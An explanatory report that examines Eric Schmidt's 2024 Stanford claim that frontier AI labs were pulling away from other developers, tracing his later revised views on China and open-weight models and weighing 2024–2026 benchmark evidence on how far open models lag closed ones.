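# Eric Schmidt's claim that the gap between frontier AI labs and everyone else is widening

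## What did Schmidt say at Stanford, and when?

In April 2024, Eric Schmidt told a class at Stanford University that the gap between the three leading AI models and everybody else seemed to be growing, and that the big companies were telling him they needed tens of billions of dollars. The public heard the remark four months later, when Stanford put a video of the class online. Schmidt, an American computer scientist, businessman and investor, was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. He was then executive chairman until 2018, a board member of Google's parent company, Alphabet, until 2019 and a technical adviser until February 2020 (Royle, 2024, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt apologizes for remote-work rant against old employer*). He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress.

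The class was "The AI Awakening", a course on AI and the economy that Stanford lists as both ECON 295 and CS 323. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, teaches it with a guest speaker most weeks. Schmidt answered questions from Brynjolfsson and then from the students, so his claim was a conversational remark, less precise than a prepared statement.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. A trained model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight (often loosely called open source), and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. A closed model stays on the developer's machines, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. Whether a model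 is closed is a separate matter from whether it is at the frontier, though the two were easy to confuse in early 2024, when the frontier models were closed and the best-known open-weight models were somewhat weaker. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, published its models' weights, while many small companies sold closed models.

### The wording

Brynjolfsson opened by asking where AI was going in the next year or two. Schmidt first described models that can take in much longer texts, agents that carry out tasks, and systems that turn a plain instruction into a working program. Turning to the industry, he said, "Every six months I oscillate." "At the moment", he said, the gap between the frontier models, of which he counted "only three", and everybody else "appears to me to be getting larger". Six months earlier he had been "convinced that the gap was getting smaller", so he had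 "invested lots of money in the little companies". "Now I'm not so sure," he said. He said the big companies were telling him they needed "$10 billion, $20 billion, $50 billion, $100 billion". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom Schmidt called a close friend, believed it would take "about $300 billion, maybe more". Schmidt had worked out how much energy that implied and had gone to the White House to say that the United States should become best friends with Canada, which has hydropower.

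Schmidt hedged this claim. He was describing how things looked to him as an investor at that moment, and he had just said that his view flips twice a year. He mentioned the money right after saying "Now I'm not so sure", so he presumably meant it as the reason for his doubt, though he never quite said so.

He also gave no measure of the gap, and whether it is widening can depend on the measure. His remark could refer to a score gap, the difference between two models' results on the same test at the same date, or to a time lag, the number of months before a follower matches what the leader could already do. Suppose the leader gains two points a month on some test and a follower trails by six months, or 12 points. If the leader's pace doubles to four points a month while the lag shrinks to four months, the follower is 16 points behind, so the score gap has grown even though the time lag has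 shrunk.

Schmidt put "everybody else" and, by implication, "the little companies" on the other side of the gap. Open-weight models come up only later, after Brynjolfsson returns to the subject and says that Schmidt thinks "the leaders are pulling away from the rest". Headlines and summaries have since attributed that phrase to Schmidt, but it is Brynjolfsson's. Schmidt seems to have answered "Right now", then discussed whether the French company Mistral could afford to keep giving its models away. In an answer about China, he spoke of the frontier models driving forward together with "a few of the open source models", which suggests that he did not think every open model was falling behind.

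In his answer about China, Schmidt made a second claim, about countries. He said the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China" and guessed it would "get a few more years ahead", because American export controls kept the best chips out of Chinese hands. This lead is separate from the lead of three companies over all others, and either could shrink while the other grew. His later revisions mostly concern China.

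### Transcripts and paraphrases

The available transcripts are unofficial and differ slightly in wording. After Schmidt counts three frontier models, one transcript has him saying "I'll review who they are", another has "I'll refute who they are", and Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements* has "I refuse to say who they are". The last is most likely correct, because "refute" makes no sense there and sounds much like "refuse", and Schmidt does not go on to name the three.

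That does not make Scraps from the Loft the best text overall, because it is an edited version with a commentator's remarks mixed in, and it has people at startups working "like crazy" where Royle quotes Schmidt as saying "like hell". But it labels the speakers, which two other transcripts do not. It attributes to the interviewer the line that Stargate, a giant data-center project that press reports then linked to OpenAI and Microsoft, would cost $100 billion, as well as a later sentence about "$100 billion, $300 billion data centers". A reader of an unlabeled transcript could easily take both for Schmidt's. However, it includes the words "right now" in Brynjolfsson's question about the leaders, which removes what appears to be Schmidt's reply, and with it one of his hedges. The core of the passage is the same in every version: the growing gap, the reversal since six months before and the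 sums of money.

Paraphrases have distorted Schmidt's remarks more. Birmingham (2024), in *Ex-Google chief Eric Schmidt says AI's impact over two years will be*, wrote that frontier models "like OpenAI and Anthropic" seemed to Schmidt to be "pulling away from the pack", but Schmidt withheld those two names and did not say "pulling away". He also said only that "it" would take $300 billion, with nothing nearby for "it" to refer to. Hetzner (2024), in *Google's ex-CEO isn't licensed to give financial advice*, took the sum as Altman's price for developing artificial general intelligence, while Birmingham took it as what OpenAI needed as a company. Schmidt's words don't favor either reading, and he was reporting what somebody else believed. Nor did he say whether the $10 billion to $100 billion was for one model, one data center or several years of spending.

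### The date and the video

The course syllabus, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The AI Awakening* (2024), lists Schmidt's session, "The Age of AI", for Tuesday, April 9, 2024, at 4:30 p.m. Stanford last updated the syllabus on May 15, five weeks after the session, so the entry is unlikely to be a plan that later changed. The recording is also consistent with that date. Near the end, Schmidt or Brynjolfsson (the transcripts that include the exchange don't show which) tells the students that the investor Reid Hoffman is coming next week, which is then corrected to "Two weeks from now." The syllabus lists Hoffman for April 23, two weeks after Schmidt. Schmidt also described American aid to Ukraine as stuck in Congress, which passed it later that April.

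Stanford's School of Engineering posted the video on YouTube on Tuesday, August 13, Shibu reported in *Entrepreneur*, and it had more than 40,000 views by the next afternoon. A different remark drew the attention. Asked why Google had lost the initiative in AI to OpenAI and Anthropic, Schmidt answered that Google had decided that work-life balance and working from home were "more important than winning". After the row that followed, he told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I misspoke about Google and their work hours." Royle adds that he did not elaborate. The video came down at his request, but he did not retract his claim about the gap.

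Many reports date the talk by its video, which came out in August. Hetzner wrote on August 16 that Schmidt had spoken to the students "this week". Quartz put the talk in July, and Birmingham still called it recent in September. Lee's *Ex-Google CEO walked back claims that remote work is hurting Google* correctly dates the lecture to April. The date matters for testing the claim because Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open-weight model, in July 2024. A reader who dates the remark to August will judge it against a model that Schmidt had not seen.

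### What he had thought before

Two texts from before the talk show Schmidt's earlier position. The first is an April 2023 essay, *Does one large model rule them all?*, which Brynjolfsson put at the top of the reading list for Schmidt's session under the title "Does One Model Rule Them All?". In it, Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia disputed what they called a prevalent belief that fewer than five organizations, each with a large general model, would dominate AI, and that those models would power every significant product. "We believe the contrary!" they wrote.

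Most of their argument is about specialized systems. When a task is valuable, users reward every gain in quality, and gains come from fitting the system to the task. Their example is the self-driving car, whose software combines separate components for planning and detection. Replacing all of it with GPT-4 would have been a disaster. If a much stronger successor to GPT-4 could help with driving, they expected engineers to plug it in as one component, find its weak spots, and patch it or replace it with something made for cars. They also expected companies with valuable private data to build their own systems rather than hand that data over.

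On general models themselves Raghu and colleagues described a contest between two forces. One they called efficiency: published research, cheaper computing and open datasets keep lowering the cost of matching what an expensive model can do. The other was "cost-based utility", by which they meant that the more a useful model costs to build, the longer it takes others to bring that cost down. For the best models of early 2023 they expected efficiency to win and the models to become commodities, with many suppliers offering much the same thing. For future models they set out three cases:

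- If costs stay about where they are, general models become commodities.
- If costs rise tenfold and usefulness shows diminishing returns, they still become commodities.
- If costs rise tenfold and usefulness rises in proportion, a small number of very expensive general models escape that fate.

They declined to say which was most likely. The Stanford remark looks more like a move from the first case on this list toward the third than a complete change of mind. What the big companies had told Schmidt bears on the cost half of the condition. He was more guarded about the usefulness half. Later in the class he said there was a belief in the market that "the invention of intelligence has infinite return", and he expected a "huge investment bubble" before things sorted themselves out. The essay's main prediction, about specialized systems, could hold whether the gap between general models widened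 or narrowed.

The second text, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, is Schmidt's written statement for the US Senate's AI Insight Forum on national security. It dates from November 2023, since it mentions the meeting of Presidents Biden and Xi in California "earlier this month". Schmidt divided models into frontier models, "large and very expensive to train", and mid-tier models, which were smaller, cheaper and often open. He named OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Alphabet's Gemini and Inflection's Pi as frontier models, and gave Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's 7B as examples of the middle tier. The consensus, he wrote, was that the middle tier lagged the frontier by "about eighteen months to two years".

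He then gave the case for closed and open models. Advocates of closed models argued that their greater resources would let them align their models more closely with human values and surpass open models in capability within two to three years. That forecast is odd, because he had just placed the mostly open middle tier well behind. Advocates of open models argued that transparency suited governments and other users, that they would move faster, and that they could combine open models into something safer and more powerful than the closed ones. Schmidt called it "a contest for the ages" and did not pick a winner.

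Schmidt told the students that six months before the class, in October 2023, he was convinced that the gap was shrinking. A statement written the next month fits a little awkwardly with that, because it gives a lag of up to two years and no suggestion that the lag was getting shorter. The essay comes closer to the conviction he remembered, but it was already about six months old by that October. The evidence that he held this view in the autumn of 2023 is mainly his own word and the investments he said he had made.

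The three models Schmidt would not name were probably OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. This assumes that his list in April was still the four from the earlier statement, minus Inflection, whose leaders had by then taken much of the company to Microsoft.

### His investments

Schmidt had investments on several sides of the question. Hetzner put his fortune at nearly $24 billion and quoted him telling the class, "I essentially invest in everything". Schmidt's reason was that he could not work out who would win. He told the students that he was "obviously an investor" in Mistral, was funding a Paris group that claimed to have a new kind of model architecture, and had invested in all three or four companies he knew of that were trying to make programmers more productive. He had already disclosed in the Senate statement that he was an investor in many of the companies making mid-tier models.

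A growing gap was therefore bad for a good part of his own portfolio, which is some evidence that he was sincere, though weaker than if he had invested only in small companies. He was also arguing for more AI funding. He called for $32 billion for non-defense AI research in his Senate statement, and he summed up his commission's report for the students as "we're ahead, we need to stay ahead, and we need lots of money". The idea that only enormous sums can win the AI race supports that argument. Much of his evidence also came from the heads of companies that were trying to raise those sums.

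## Did he change his mind after DeepSeek?

Schmidt changed his mind about China, but he had done so by November 2024, two months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the open-weight model that set off a fall in technology stocks. He does not appear to have withdrawn his claim that frontier AI takes enormous amounts of capital. Since Stanford, he has revised his views by different amounts on three gaps: between the frontier labs and all other developers, between the United States and China, and between closed and open-weight models.

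At Stanford he said the United States was "a couple of years ahead" of China and that he expected the lead to grow. Elsewhere in 2024 he put the lead at two or three years, according to TechCrunch's *Eric Schmidt says DeepSeek marks a ‘turning point’* (2025).

### Before R1

In November 2024, Schmidt said at Harvard's Institute of Politics that the United States was falling behind, The Harvard Crimson reported. A year earlier, he had said there that it was leading. He told the moderator, Graham Allison, who writes about US–China relations, that a successor to Allison's book would need a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area". He said that he and other experts had never expected to keep software from China, because "it leaks". They had thought they could hold back China's hardware, "and it worked for a while", but Chinese firms now seemed to have put together enough chips "to pull it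 off".

The Crimson's reporters also wrote of China's "newfound lead", a stronger claim than any they quote from Schmidt. In a Bloomberg interview that month, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he described something closer to parity. He said he had been convinced that China was two to two and a half years behind, but "I'm now wrong". In the previous couple of weeks, he said, Chinese companies had released rivals to the best American models, "which I never thought would be possible". He named Alibaba's Qwen and a second model that the transcript spells "Hongyong", presumably Tencent's Hunyuan. "It looks like they've caught up or they're very close behind," he said.

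So the forecast of a growing American lead lasted about seven months. The claim about capital was easier to defend at this point. Alibaba and Tencent are two of the richest companies in China, and at Harvard Schmidt attributed the country's progress in catching up partly to its spending. He said the government subsidizes AI companies and "they over-invest in key areas".

### DeepSeek and open models

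R1 was a harder case for Schmidt, because DeepSeek was a much smaller company than its American rivals and had reportedly spent far less. He responded on January 28, 2025, in a *Washington Post* op-ed written with Dhaval Adjodah. According to Xinhua's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025), they called DeepSeek's rise "a turning point" in the global race and argued that the United States had to do more on open-source AI, because China had shown it could compete with the big technology companies on fewer resources. They also wanted the leading labs to share their training methods, and they called for more investment in infrastructure, including Stargate, even though DeepSeek's low spending could have suggested that money mattered less than Schmidt had thought.

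Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape* counts Schmidt among the skeptics of open models whose minds DeepSeek appeared to have changed, since a year earlier he had worried about Western open models spreading around the world. This is partly right, but the change was mainly in what he wanted the United States to do. He had not said at Stanford that open models were falling behind as a group, so he had no such claim to retract.

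He explained his new position to the *Financial Times* in February. Most of the top American models were closed, he said, with Meta's Llama as the exception, and if nothing changed, "China will ultimately become the open-source leader", as quoted in Slashdot's *Ex-Google Chief Warns West To Focus On Open-Source AI*. He worried that Western universities might then be unable to afford the closed models and that their science would suffer. This concern is about the cost of using a good model, not the cost of building one.

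Schmidt also wasn't asking the closed labs to give up their approach. Sam Altman had recently said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history in keeping its models closed, and Schmidt replied that Altman had been "a little too quick" to say so.

Schmidt later returned to his old worry about open models, this time focusing on China. In May 2026 he said that China was spreading its technology around the world with little control over it, and that somebody with bad intentions could add dangerous capabilities to a DeepSeek model. He said the major American models at least had companies managing them, so people knew whom to contact and the police or the military could respond quickly. He seems to believe both that open models are dangerous and that the United States should make more of them, because otherwise everyone will use the Chinese ones. These beliefs are compatible, but he hasn't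 said much about how to weigh one against the other.

### How far behind is China?

In March 2025 Schmidt and his co-authors published a paper warning against treating AI as an all-or-nothing race for dominance, Fortune (2025) reported. He made a related argument that June at the AI+ Expo in Washington, where he described a competitor that is advancing quickly and is only about six months behind the United States. Fortune (2025) describes the six months as part of a "hypothetical doomsday scenario", which Schmidt had already used in a TED talk. He was asking what two countries in that position might do to each other, not estimating how far behind China is.

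By September 2025 he was giving the export controls some credit again. He said at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, that they had constrained China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities, according to *'Major Geopolitical Issue'*. He added that China lacked the capital markets to pay for the most expensive strategies. Chinese companies were strong in practical applications and open models, according to Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025). This differs considerably from his account at Harvard, where he said the controls had worked only "for a while".

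He also predicted at the summit that most of the world would choose China's open models over America's closed ones. On another occasion he said that poorer countries would adopt Chinese models because they are free, "not because they're better". A model can gain users while trailing in capability, so predicting that Chinese models will spread is not the same as predicting that they will catch up. Reports of his warnings often fail to distinguish the two predictions.

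Schmidt drew some of these distinctions himself that December in *TIME*. *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025) describes the AI race as "multiple overlapping contests". In the contest between the United States and China, he wrote, American frontier labs still led the push toward AGI, "investing extraordinary sums", while China was betting on adoption. He cited a poll in which 60% of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of American workers. He treated open against closed systems as a separate contest, and here his view had changed. In February he had warned that China would become the open-source leader. Now he wanted the United States to "reclaim" that position, so he must have thought the country had already lost it. He concluded that America's greatest risk was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". He did not include the gap he had described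 at Stanford, between a few companies and all the rest, among the contests.

The six-month figure for China does appear in 2026. On June 25 of that year, a clip of Schmidt criticizing Chinese open-source AI trended on Chinese social media. ITHome's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源：不受我们控制，我很不喜欢* (2026) traced it to the AI+ Expo of May 2026. Schmidt also spoke at the expo in June 2025, but a transcript of the 2026 talk, CEOInterviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), contains the same points in the same order. In it he says DeepSeek V4 came out the week before, which rules out the 2025 expo.

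The transcript gives dollar sums in yen and seems to be a translation back into English, so its exact wording is unreliable. Its sentence about China could mean either that China is less than six months behind or that it will catch up within six months. ITHome reports the first meaning, which also fits Schmidt's next remark, that six months is no time at all in this industry. He also said that the chip controls had recently become less effective, because Chinese developers were getting close to the best American models on much weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips.

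Schmidt told the same audience that a year earlier he had thought China was one to two years behind. That is hard to reconcile with his statement to Bloomberg in November 2024 that China had caught up or nearly caught up. He may have meant only certain models when he spoke to Bloomberg, or he may have returned to a longer estimate during 2025, which would fit his remarks about export controls that September. Either way, his estimates did not fall steadily from two years to six months.

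He repeated the figure on October 22, 2026, at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco. He said the gap had shrunk from one or two years to about six months, and that China had the advantage in the cost of its models and how quickly it put them to use. He again expected most countries to end up with Chinese models. This comes from *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), a short item in the state newspaper China Daily, which also reports him saying that China is not America's enemy. He had said the same to an American audience in March, so there is no particular reason to doubt the report.

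All of these figures are time lags, and Schmidt has not explained how he arrives at them. At Harvard he argued that the first country to build AGI could use it to do science much faster than people can, so that "even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified". If that is right, a six-month lead around the time AGI is built could matter more than the two-year lead he described at Stanford.

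### The claim about capital

At Stanford, Schmidt had relayed requests for $10 billion to $100 billion without saying what the money would buy. In March 2026, he said at the Abundance Summit, a conference run by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, that a gigawatt of data-center capacity costs about $50 billion in hardware, software and buildings, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2026). At that rate, the $100 billion buys two gigawatts, and the $300 billion he had attributed to Altman buys six. He also cited an estimate that the United States would be 92 gigawatts short of power by 2030. A hundred gigawatts would cost $5 trillion, which he thought American investors could raise over five years.

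Diamandis asked whether the frontier labs were converging or whether one of them would pull ahead. Schmidt treated this as a question about capital and how many such companies the world has room for. He said at least ten, using numbers he said he was making up. Most would be American, with a few in China, one or two in Europe and perhaps one in India. He said nobody could predict the winners, but the companies "need so much money" that they had to keep winning.

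Ten is much higher than the three frontier models he counted in 2024, but the comparison is loose because three was a count of existing models and ten was a guess about how many companies the market could support. In both cases, being in the group still depends on money. He made this point more strongly in May 2026, when he said that the real constraint on AI was money, not energy, and that very few companies or countries could supply it.

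Two months earlier he had called electricity the real constraint in America. The statements may be compatible if American labs can raise the money but struggle to find power, while most other countries can't raise the money. He has been less consistent about China. In March he said that Chinese investors, unlike American ones, would not take such risks, much as he had argued in September. In May he said that China probably could provide the capital, and that he would like to find out whether it was doing so.

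The one thing Schmidt has named that would change his mind about cost is a major algorithmic breakthrough on the scale of the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models use. Without one, he said in May, the industry can't escape its cost structure. He admires DeepSeek's work but evidently doesn't consider it a breakthrough of that scale. When people say better algorithms will reduce the need for hardware, he answers that efficiency leads to new uses, so "you need even more power and even more computers".

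That is a reasonable argument about total demand, but it does little to support the claim that others will be shut out. Suppose better algorithms halve the cost of matching last year's best model. The leaders may well spend the savings on something bigger, and their bills will keep rising, but a follower can still build last year's model for half the price.

His financial interests have also changed. In 2024 he had money in many small AI companies, so a widening gap would have hurt him. By March 2026 he had started a data-center company with friends, and in May he said he had built several data-center businesses. He has also been chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company, since March 2025, and he gave his stake in it as his reason for favoring data centers in space. He now stands to gain when AI companies spend more on computing. This doesn't make $50 billion per gigawatt wrong,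 and he has been open about these businesses. But his opinion on whether there is a bubble has moved in the same direction as his investments. He told the Stanford students to expect a "huge investment bubble", and in March 2026 he said of a bubble, "There's no sign of this."

"Partly reversed" is therefore a fair description of his Stanford remarks as a whole, but it is too mild for what he said about China, where he expected a lead of several years and now sees one of several months. It is harder to apply to his remark about three frontier models and everybody else, which he seems never to have revisited. But "everybody else" included Alibaba and DeepSeek in April 2024, and if they have come within six months of the best American models, the gap cannot have grown for everybody, at least when measured in time.

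## Have other developers fallen further behind in capability?

The time lag between the frontier labs and the best of the other developers has not grown since 2024, and it may have shrunk. Most estimates for 2026 put the strongest open-weight models three to eight months behind the strongest closed ones. However, the gap in test scores has often grown, and some companies that were close behind in 2024 later dropped well back. Nearly all of this evidence compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is not quite Schmidt's comparison, but it is the nearest available because many of the strongest developers outside the frontier labs publish their weights.

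### Score gaps and time lags

The gap in scores can grow even if the time lag stays constant. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Using METR's data, Firefox maker Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. If both figures hold, the leader's horizon stays 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times the follower's, so the gap in hours grows as both horizons lengthen.

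Mozilla gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. A follower 4.4 months behind would have a horizon of 6.9 hours, a gap of 5.1 hours. A year earlier, with the same lag and doubling time, the leader would have been at 2.6 hours and the follower at 1.5, a gap of 1.1 hours. The gap in hours therefore more than quadruples in a year, even though the lag in months stays the same. Somebody with a ten-hour task would notice the difference, but it might not matter to anyone who can wait five months.

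Tests with a maximum score have the opposite bias. Once the leader is near 100%, its score can hardly rise, so a follower that keeps improving will close the gap, however long that takes.

Score gaps also jump whenever somebody releases a model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Six weeks later Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American labs had released stronger models in the meantime.

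### From Llama 3 to R1

Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the month of Schmidt's talk, and Llama 3.1 405B that July (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the summer, scored 130. Epoch AI treats the two as level, and both stayed level with the frontier until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. By this measure, the gap that Schmidt saw growing in April closed within about three months.

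Yet in November 2024 Epoch AI also estimated that open models were about a year behind, TIME reported. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Both findings can be true because closed models had been improving slowly, so a model could trail by more than a year and still score almost as high. The top score on the index rose only from about 126 to 130 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

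Closed models then improved quickly because OpenAI had trained models to reason at length before answering. Its o1, from December 2024, scored 140.6. DeepSeek released R1 about six weeks later, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a newsletter from that month on how R1 rivaled o1. An updated R1 from May 2025 scored 139.6, roughly level with o1, but by then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 144.

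Whether followers have gained or lost ground since then depends heavily on when the comparison starts. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks the lag on the Artificial Analysis index and finds that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, less than a month after V3.

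The same difficulty affects Stanford's annual AI Index, which uses ratings from Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. In the 2025 edition, the best closed model's lead over the best open one fell from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in about a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still has a section on convergence at the frontier, but it also shows that the closed lead had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The lead is therefore less than half what it was in January 2024, but more than six times what it was in August 2024, when Stanford posted Schmidt's video.

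These percentages are hard to interpret because the ratings have an arbitrary zero point. At a rating of about 1,500, a 3.3% lead is roughly 50 points, which means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 57% of the time.

### The lag in 2026

Most estimates of the lag start with an open model's result and find when closed models first did that well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the two results. Mozilla fits trends to METR's data in what it calls a simplified reproduction.

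For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This generous rule gives a shorter lag when the scores are noisier. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

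The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, using a method from the statistics of school exams. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI (2026) estimated these values for 35 models on 16 benchmarks and compared the best Chinese models with the American trend. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, compares models on cybersecurity tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI has a separate cyber index.

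| Source | Open model | What was tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | General capability | 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo (American) | General capability | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best available each day | General capability | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Trend across open models | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 |
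| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report and eight months on CAISI's. In mathematics it nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scoring 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one test and tying at 96% on another. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, and 46% to 79% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning. Across all the tests, the difference in ratings means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

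CAISI is not neutral, since its work includes advancing American leadership in AI. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to rule out a faulty setup. It has also reported shorter lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model from June 2026 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier and, in cybersecurity, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier.

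Score gaps between the two countries vary even more. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put China 6% behind in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The AI Index had measured a gap of only 2.7% in March, using Arena. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, which makes sense only if the record excludes the Arena figure.

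### Reasons to think the gap is larger

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI and chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era. People design a test to separate the models of the day, and developers train toward it until nearly every model scores well and the test no longer separates them. At the start of a new era, a frontier lab jumps ahead on something the old tests hardly measure, such as working as an agent. An index full of old tests will then understate the lead, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in mathematics illustrate.

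Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Closed labs can tune to public tests too, but Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers do so more.

Open models also tend to do worse on long or unfamiliar work. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41% at finding several facts in a text of a million tokens (word fragments). On Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly, which few developers can have trained for, open models are about seven months behind.

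Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, shows that the gap with the best American models depends heavily on the kind of task. After K3 came first in a test of building websites, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Five days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, which involved turning known browser flaws into working attacks, the best American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and K3 in none.

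Labs also keep some models to themselves or restrict who can use them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. In CAISI's July assessment, Mythos scored 57% on the browser test, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best public model in the comparison, and 21% for GLM-5.2. Including Mythos widens the lead over GLM-5.2 from 20 points to 36. But Mythos barely beat GPT-5.5 at rewriting software and scored lower than GPT-5.5 on a set of hacking puzzles.

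Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable, which is generally available, has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Restricting access to Mythos therefore hides little about its performance on general tests. Models that labs never release are a bigger problem, because outsiders can't measure them at all.

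Schmidt claimed that the gap is widening, but most of these objections concern its size. If tests have always understated followers' lag by four months, the true lag is four months longer but no more likely to be growing. The objections support Schmidt's claim only if the bias has increased. That is possible, particularly for unreleased models, but I know of no measurement that settles it. The British cyber tests suggest that the gap has narrowed, since the lag they measured fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

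### Reasons to think it is shrinking

Mozilla finds that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, a follower now 4.4 months behind would catch up in about 11 months. The same trends imply that open models were more than nine months behind a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate that the lag had averaged about three and a half months since 2023, though the two use different tests. The faster doubling is evidence of catching up, but too uncertain to extrapolate far.

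Cloutier and colleagues similarly find that with each new era they define, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. That model is a somewhat easier target than the current leader, because a better model has usually taken the lead by then. For this reason, Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up."

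Forecasts that followers will draw level have a poor record so far. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin used the same kind of lag chart to predict when an open model would reach the frontier. On the predicted date, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

The leading labs have far more computing power than other developers, but their lead has not clearly widened. 4o4-ai quotes Lambert as finding it "surprising" that this advantage had not increased it. In the quoted post, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert says closed labs might still pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their many users.

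*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that open models were already good enough at hacking to defeat the purpose of restricting the best models. The tests of Kimi K3 a month later suggest that this conclusion was premature for the most serious attacks. Still, if open models lag by half a year, restricting a model delays open access to similar capabilities by about that long.

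### Who is "everybody else"?

More companies are near the top now than when Schmidt counted three models. Six months after his talk, Kahn (2024) reported the change in *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*. In October 2026, four companies (Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google) were within five points of the top of the Artificial Analysis index. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, at least seven were within ten points of the leader: those four plus Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai, the maker of GLM. But ten points is a loose standard, which Meta and Alibaba would also have met in mid-2024.

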